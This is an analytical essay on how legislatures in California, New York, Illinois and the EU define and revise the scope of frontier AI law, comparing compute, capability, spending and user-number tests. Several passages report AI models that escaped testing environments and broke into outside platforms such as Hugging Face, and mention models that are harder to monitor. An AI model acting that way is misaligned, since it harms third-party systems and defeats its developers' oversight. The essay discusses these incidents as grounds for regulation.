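Having someone other than the developer run the tests would reduce the conflict of interest. Hashim and colleagues report that under the proposed federal SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations instead. Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The state has recently passed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verifiers and the other a registry of AI auditors.

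Testing models one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make biological threats and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Both might do poorly on a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but the agent could consult the weaker model. Testers could examine the two together if they knew the company might connect them.

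Capability thresholds also came up in the debate over the duties in SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to an earlier version would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they did about it. A capability threshold is easier to write into law when used this way, because the statute has already settled which developers it covers.

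### A capability-based definition of the frontier

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written by Michelle Lopes Maldonado in August 2026, proposes using capabilities for the scope test itself. The Center, a think tank that criticized the AI Act's original definition of AI as too broad, wants exceptional rules for only a few models. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax". She accepts that a narrow definition can leave out risky models and mentions distillation as one cause.

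Her evidence against a fixed compute line includes Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first model to pass that figure was Grok 3, in February 2025.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a "dynamic definition". CAISI would base it on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. It would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

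For cyberattacks, CAISI's definition might cover any general-purpose model that can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. The same test would apply to large and distilled models. It would share the timing problem of other capability tests, and CAISI would still have to settle who runs it and which developers must submit their models. CAISI could consult the people who know most about testing these models, but some of them would work for companies that would benefit from a high cut-off.

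Maldonado wants the category to follow dangerous capabilities and also to stay small, but these aims can conflict. Suppose five models can break into the hospital in 2027 and eighty can in 2029. If CAISI keeps the same task, the category grows to eighty, much like the growth she criticises under the compute threshold. If CAISI makes the task harder so that only five models qualify, it exempts 75 models with an ability it recently considered dangerous enough to regulate.

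Releasing them could be right if hospitals had repaired the weaknesses in the meantime. But CAISI would need to examine the hospitals to know that, because it couldn't work it out from the number of capable models. Maldonado cites the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities as one that moves, but it moves with a model's rank rather than with the danger.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's company test

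Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI law to large developers, whatever the properties or uses of their particular models. In their example, the law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Research and development is relevant if it is for models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical person. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and they suggest that a legislature could count spending on compute alone.

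(Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Ball later joined the White House science office, and Singer and colleagues, whose report he advised on, list him as now working at OpenAI, a company that this trigger would surely cover.)

A company knows its budget early, so this test can apply before training starts. Its accountants can calculate the figure and an auditor can check it, although they may disagree about which salaries belong to covered research. The test is also largely neutral about method, because a company has the same duties whether it spends its billion on one enormous model or a hundred small ones. But the sample definition mentions deep neural networks "or comparable machine learning architectures", so the test isn't entirely neutral.

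One reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give for regulating companies rather than models is that companies change more slowly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, although OpenAI was plainly at the frontier. Legislators can more easily track which companies are spending billions than how training methods are changing.

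They also argue that some risks don't come from the properties of any model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. A company might also quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent such things, and a law that applied only to models would not cover that decision.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI systems with medicines and financial products. Regulators approve medicines one by one, and the manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its developer has to keep watching for new attacks and repairing weaknesses.

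A company test also avoids disputes about when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and add software around them, and requiring a full report after every small change would make little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models. It might also have to report before making a decision that could greatly increase capability or the risk of severe harm. Under such a rule, a large company could not leave an efficient model out of its reports just because training took fewer than 10^26 operations.

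According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The annual spending threshold is a tenth of the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, so the bill would cover many more companies.

A developer might try to stay below either figure by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. This seems right, and California already adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

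### Small firms and open-weight models

A more serious objection to company-size tests is that a small company can make a hazardous model. California's working group cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. It noted that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by measures such as head count. A general measure of company size can also include a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

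Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure avoids the second mistake, because it would cover a supermarket chain with $30 billion in revenue only if the chain also spent $1 billion developing general AI. But the measure still wouldn't cover the small developer. The distilled model discussed earlier took about $3 million worth of compute, including the compute used to generate its training data, so its developer could make 300 such models in a year and still spend less than $1 billion on compute.

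Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, create another gap. Suppose a covered company publishes a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, and a stranger fine-tunes a copy until it no longer refuses. The company may have had to test for this beforehand, but the stranger has no duties. If the original developer was small, nobody in the chain was covered. Open-weight models are also less like banks than like the pill in this respect, because a developer can't monitor or repair copies that run on other people's computers.

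Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the leading firms, and they admit they have no very good answer for models that would then fall outside the rules. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems will bring risks that differ in kind or degree from those of older ones. This is a good reason to include a company test, but not to rely on it alone.

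A spending trigger can also stop applying too soon. A developer that spends $1.2 billion in 2026, $600 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028 would be covered under the sample wording until the end of 2027. In 2028 it would have no duties, even if millions of people still used the model it trained in 2026.

### User numbers

Meyers and colleagues briefly suggest the number of users as another simple threshold. They call it imperfect but technologically neutral, and therefore more likely to last. They think it is easier to measure than compute and much harder to game. A developer can change its training method to use less compute without losing anything, but it would lose business by reducing its number of users.

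The threshold is based on the idea that risk is proportional to the number of people exposed. This is roughly true for accidents in ordinary use. If a model's medical advice seriously harms one user in a million each year, it will harm about 50 people if it has 50 million users and probably nobody if it has 5,000.

The number of users can also affect the risk of deliberate misuse. Suppose one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack. A service with 5 million randomly chosen users would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one such person, compared with 1 percent for a service with 10,000 users. But attackers don't choose models at random; they look for a capable model with weak safeguards, which may have few other users.

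Counting users is harder than Meyers and colleagues suggest. If a software firm buys access to a model and builds it into a product for 2 million people, the law would have to specify whether that counts as one user or 2 million. One person may also run a thousand agents at once. California's working group warns that developers may not have the data, especially when their models are open, and that regulators may need other ways to monitor the market. A platform can count downloads, but one download could serve a single hobbyist or an entire company.

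The working group also thinks that a model's impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount. A model that helps a few public agencies decide who receives benefits could do more damage than one that suggests captions to millions of people. A law could give such uses more weight, but it would then have to list them, and the measure would lose much of its simplicity.

The greatest weakness of user numbers as a test is that they don't cover models before release. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The Governor of California's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A developer might also keep a model for its own use, such as trading on financial markets, and never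 have any customers for it.

User numbers are a poor basis for deciding whether a developer should test a model for hacking before release, but a better one for duties that begin after release. If a developer finds a flaw in a model that three hundred other products use, the number of people who depend on those products is a good reason to make the developer warn its customers, even if training the model took little compute.

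### Combining the tests

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of SB 53's requirements already depend on both compute and revenue. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators added the revenue condition to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

A condition joined by "and" can only remove models from a law's scope, so California's revenue condition can correct over-inclusion but can't bring in a dangerous model that the compute test has missed. That would take a condition joined by "or", which can only add models. LawAI recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by capability evaluations, and this combination has the same limit as California's. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, nobody has to evaluate an efficient model below it.

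LawAI defends compute as a filter, arguing that if two models use the same amount of inference compute, the one with more training still tends to perform better. This supports using a filter, but a legislature would need other grounds for choosing the threshold.

A hypothetical laboratory with forty employees trains a general-purpose model using 6 × 10^24 operations. The model is as good as the leading models at breaking into company networks. The laboratory spends $80 million a year, has $30 million in revenue and serves 2,000 business customers. In the table, the scope test changes step by step.

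| Scope test | Covers the efficient model? | Errors it removes | Errors it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | No | Starting point | Starting point |
| Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | No | Drops harmless large models from small companies | Drops dangerous large models from small companies |
| Compute above 10^24 and a dangerous score on a capability test | Yes, if testers draw out the ability | Adds efficient dangerous models; drops failed large ones | Drops dangerous models that testers underrate; makes more developers pay for tests |
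| The previous test, or a developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes, on the same condition | Adds a large laboratory's underrated models and risky combinations | Adds that laboratory's harmless models |
| The previous test, but only for models with at least 10,000 business users | No | Drops some models that hardly anyone uses | Drops the efficient model and every unreleased one |

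The capability test helps here only because the filter has been lowered to 10^24. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, the chips for a run of that size cost about $700,000, so the filter would include many companies that could not afford an extensive evaluation. The legislature could reduce this burden by starting with a short, cheap test and requiring the full evaluation only for models that scored well on it. LawAI favours such tiers and suggests, for example, that smaller companies might have to report some information but not run the same evaluations as large ones. If government evaluators ran the tests, the public would bear more of the cost.

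LawAI also suggests exempting a model from some duties if, after months of deployment, it has not materially contributed to a specific kind of risk. This would work well for frequent, visible harms but much less well for rare disasters. A model with a 10 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe in any given year would still have about a 95 percent chance of not contributing to one in its first six months.

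The spending condition makes no difference to the forty-person laboratory. It is meant to cover what a large developer does inside the company, including with models that nobody has tested properly. A legislature could attach different duties to each condition, requiring safeguards for a model with a dangerous score and requiring a developer that spends heavily to report on its security and internal use of AI.

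The filter still misses the distilled model that can write ransomware, because its own training took only 6 × 10^23 operations. If the law also counted the compute used to generate its training data, as the EU does when the data stay private, the total would be 4.6 × 10^24. That is above the filter, so the developer would have to test the model. Without that counting rule, the filter would have to be set below 6 × 10^23 to catch the model, and even more developers of ordinary small models would have to run the first test. The EU's power to designate individual models avoids this extra testing, but an official or a scientist has to notice the dangerous model.

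## How the thresholds are revised

A neutral rule can cover new technology without an amendment because judges and officials can apply its existing words to new things. The reliability test that UNCITRAL wrote in 1996 works for an iris scan as well as for a typed name. Nobody can interpret 10^26 as 10^25, so a law that identifies models by a number can last, as neutrality intends, only if someone keeps the number up to date. Ohm liked specific rules because they expire and make legislators think again, but a compute threshold that no longer works stays in force and covers the wrong models.

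### The Commission's power to change the EU threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also supplement the figure with benchmarks and other indicators. It makes both kinds of change by delegated act, a measure that lets the Commission change details of a law using power the legislature gave it in advance.

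The Commission first consults experts from the member states and usually publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the act, but Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can change the proposed threshold, but they can revoke the Commission's power to set it. Otherwise, that power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes this.

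Allowing for drafting, an uncontroversial change would probably take about six months.

The phrase "state of the art" could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. The Commission could raise it to keep up if the leading companies train ever larger models, or lower it if efficient models match the leading ones with less compute. Both developments can happen in the same year, and the Act doesn't specify which matters more.

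The Commission can change its guidelines more easily, because Parliament and the Council have no veto over them. The guidelines contain the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, the one-third rule for modified models and the method of counting compute. A new counting method can move a model across the 10^25 threshold without any change to the threshold itself. This could happen to DeepSeek V4-Pro if the Commission counted the compute used to train the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into it. DeepSeek could then challenge the new method in court, since the guidelines don't bind judges.

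The Act as adopted in 2024 also schedules reviews. The Commission must check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The compute threshold has no annual check and falls under the general review of the Act, which is first due in August 2029 and then every four years.

### What the EU had changed by December 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026. The Commission had issued its guidelines in 2025 but had not used its delegated power to change it, so Parliament and the Council had no change to object to.

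The legislature amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Omnibus addressed implementation problems such as missing technical standards and unfinished national governance. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added prohibitions, but it seems to have left the compute thresholds unchanged. The rules for models kept their starting date of August 2025, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission would begin enforcing them on schedule.

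Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would probably not welcome a lower compute threshold. But the Omnibus shows that, if enough governments want a change, the EU can amend the Act itself almost as fast as the Commission could adopt a contested delegated act.

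Technical bodies can be slow to produce standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The European Parliament counts one published standard by October 2026, on quality management, and notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

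The Commission has some of the information it would need to revise the threshold. Developers of general-purpose models, including those just below 10^25, must record their training compute in the technical documentation and show it to the AI Office on request, though most open-source developers are exempt. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and about signs that new models are harder to monitor. The same issue describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, including their compute figures. Without that capacity, the Commission would be revising the threshold using unverified figures from the companies the change would affect.

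### California's yearly recommendation

In California only the legislature can change the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, explains that the Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The department must advise whether and how to change the law's definitions of frontier models and of its two classes of developer. It can therefore propose a new compute or revenue figure, but its proposal has no legal effect. When he signed the law, the Governor of California (2025) said the department would draw on technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups.

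Earlier proposals gave officials more power. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a board. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill's other condition, a training cost of more than $100 million, could change only through new legislation. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation. The legislature replaced this power with the yearly report. The committee lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with the higher revenue threshold and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

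One risk of leaving revision to the legislature is that a bill to change the 10^26-operation threshold gives every interested company a chance to reopen the penalties, reporting requirements and revenue test as well. An agency that may change only the threshold can't make concessions on those provisions.

A California bill usually passes in late summer and takes effect on the following 1 January. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, and most of it applied from January 2026. The legislature can make an urgent law effective immediately by a two-thirds vote.

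The department's evidence will also be skewed towards the largest models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. They present SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. The law is meant to produce evidence now so that legislators can act better later. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' warnings. But developers have to report incidents only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the statute merely encourages them to report incidents with other foundation models. If smaller models are becoming dangerous, the official reports may show it later than any other source.

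### The state's review of November 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and others like it, the governor ordered a faster and separate review. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to cover at least four proposals:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
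- having such organisations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which a developer loses control

None of the four concerns the compute threshold, and three rely on the existing categories. If the legislature required inspectors only at large frontier developers, a rich laboratory whose models all stayed below 10^26 would have none.

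The agency's recommendations, which the Governor of California announced on 18 November, go further than the order required. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, and order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The announced recommendations do not propose a replacement for 10^26 or address whether that figure is enough by itself.

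They would still make the figure less important. A duty that binds all AI companies doesn't need a compute threshold, and a cap on recursive self-improvement could apply to the activity regardless of model size. But "all AI companies" could include a two-person company that fine-tunes a small model for dentists. Drafters will need a scope test to exempt such companies or give them lighter duties.

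None of this is law yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Inspectors could hardly start before the state has decided who qualifies, and the September order also set deadlines for carrying out its two new laws on outside checks. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, and work on the second law, which creates the register of AI auditors, is due by December 2027.

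### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes. New York has already amended its scope test once, dropping the cost and distillation tests in March 2026, three months after the governor signed the original act. The amendment came quickly because she and the legislators had agreed on it before she signed, so its timing doesn't show how quickly New York would respond to a new fact about training methods.

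If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 next year, the other two states' laws would not change automatically. A company with a model at 5 × 10^25 would be a frontier developer in California but not in New York, and the states would lose the near-uniform definition that Davis Wright Tremaine valued. A legislature that cares about uniformity may therefore keep a poorly set threshold.

### What a year's delay costs

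Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. Put the other way round, the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months. If an ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t months it takes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/9).

After a year the requirement is down to about 40 percent of what it was.

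Suppose that in January 2027 it takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can break into a well-defended hospital network. California's threshold covers such a model. The Department of Technology sees that the number of operations required is falling and recommends lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25, less than half the number required at the time. The legislature agrees, and the new threshold takes effect in January 2028.

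| Date | Compute needed for the ability | Covered at 10^26? | Covered at 5 × 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, but not yet law |
| Mid-March 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the limit | Yes, but not yet law |
| July 2027 | 7.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes, but not yet law |
| January 2028 | 4.8 × 10^25 | No | No |

The new threshold is out of date on the day it takes effect. An agency that could have adopted the same number in six months would have had it in force from July 2027, but it would have covered the ability for only five months, until about the middle of December. Acting faster is therefore not enough, and the number also has to be low enough. Each halving of the threshold adds nine months of coverage, and a threshold of 10^25 would have covered this ability until September 2029.

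A compute threshold meant to last the four years between the EU's general reviews would have to start at about one-fortieth of the compute that a dangerous ability requires today. A threshold that low would also cover more models that don't pose the danger.

The rate is an average from research on image classifiers and language models, and the compute needed for a particular ability, such as hacking, could fall faster or more slowly. The rate also measures what the most efficient developer could do. A company that keeps using 1.2 × 10^26 operations for the same ability would still be covered.

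### Fixed, delegated and relative definitions

A legislature can fix a number in the statute, let an agency set it, or define the covered models by comparison with the best ones.

A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan around, because a developer that starts a six-month training run knows what the law will be when the run ends. California's threshold of 10^26 began as an interim figure in President Biden's executive order. It was to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, which the department would then update regularly. President Trump revoked the order before the department had issued a final rule. Three states, including California, have since adopted 10^26 as a fixed threshold.

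Like the AI Act, several proposals would let an agency set the threshold. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation" as one marker of a large company. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), supports this general approach and argues that a compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating. On that view, a statute that gives only a number leaves the definition of a frontier model incomplete.

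Relative definitions, such as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, need no amendment. But a relative threshold can rise until it no longer covers dangerous models. Suppose a law covered every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one. If the largest took 10^27 operations in January 2027, the threshold would be 10^26 and the law would cover the hospital hacker. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites findings that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. At a fourfold rate, the threshold would reach 4 × 10^26 in January 2028, when the hacking ability would need only about an eighth of that. Such a definition keeps the number of covered companies small, which is useful if the law is meant to monitor the newest and least understood systems, but it is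 a poor way to track an ability that stays dangerous when it is no longer new.

A relative definition also makes a company's duties depend on its rivals' models. When a developer starts training a model, it can't know how good the best model will be by the time it finishes, and the best model may be one that a competitor hasn't released. Developers largely avoid this guesswork under the EU's 10^25 presumption.

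### Speed against certainty and democratic control

The main objection to letting an agency set the threshold is that elected legislators should decide whom the law binds. Ojanen has this worry about the Commission's powers under the AI Act. The EU's safeguards are the veto and the power to revoke the delegation. The veto is weaker than it looks, because silence counts as consent and 361 members have to turn up and vote against a technical measure that few voters have heard of. Still, the legislature has already decided the contested matters, such as what duties to impose and which harms to address. An agency that moves the threshold to keep covering the models the legislature had in mind is carrying out those decisions. Replacing compute with a different kind of test would be a new decision, which the legislature should make.

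Legislators could also limit the agency's power to revise the threshold. They might let it choose any value between 10^25 and 10^26 but require a new law for anything outside that range. A small laboratory would then know in advance how low the agency could set the threshold, and companies would gain less by lobbying the agency.

Developers object that frequent changes to a threshold make it hard to plan. An agency could address this by announcing each change six months ahead and applying it only to training runs that start afterwards. It would then have to set the new threshold more than a third lower to allow for the delay, because at the nine-month rate the compute needed for an ability falls by that much in six months.

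The Omnibus and New York's amendment both passed within a year, so defenders of fixed numbers can cite them as evidence that revision need not be slow. But powerful people already wanted both changes. If a new algorithm lets developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, nobody powerful will push for a revision until somebody uses it. A fixed date for reviewing the thresholds would help, but the EU has none for its compute threshold until 2029. California's department reviews its thresholds every January but can only recommend changes.
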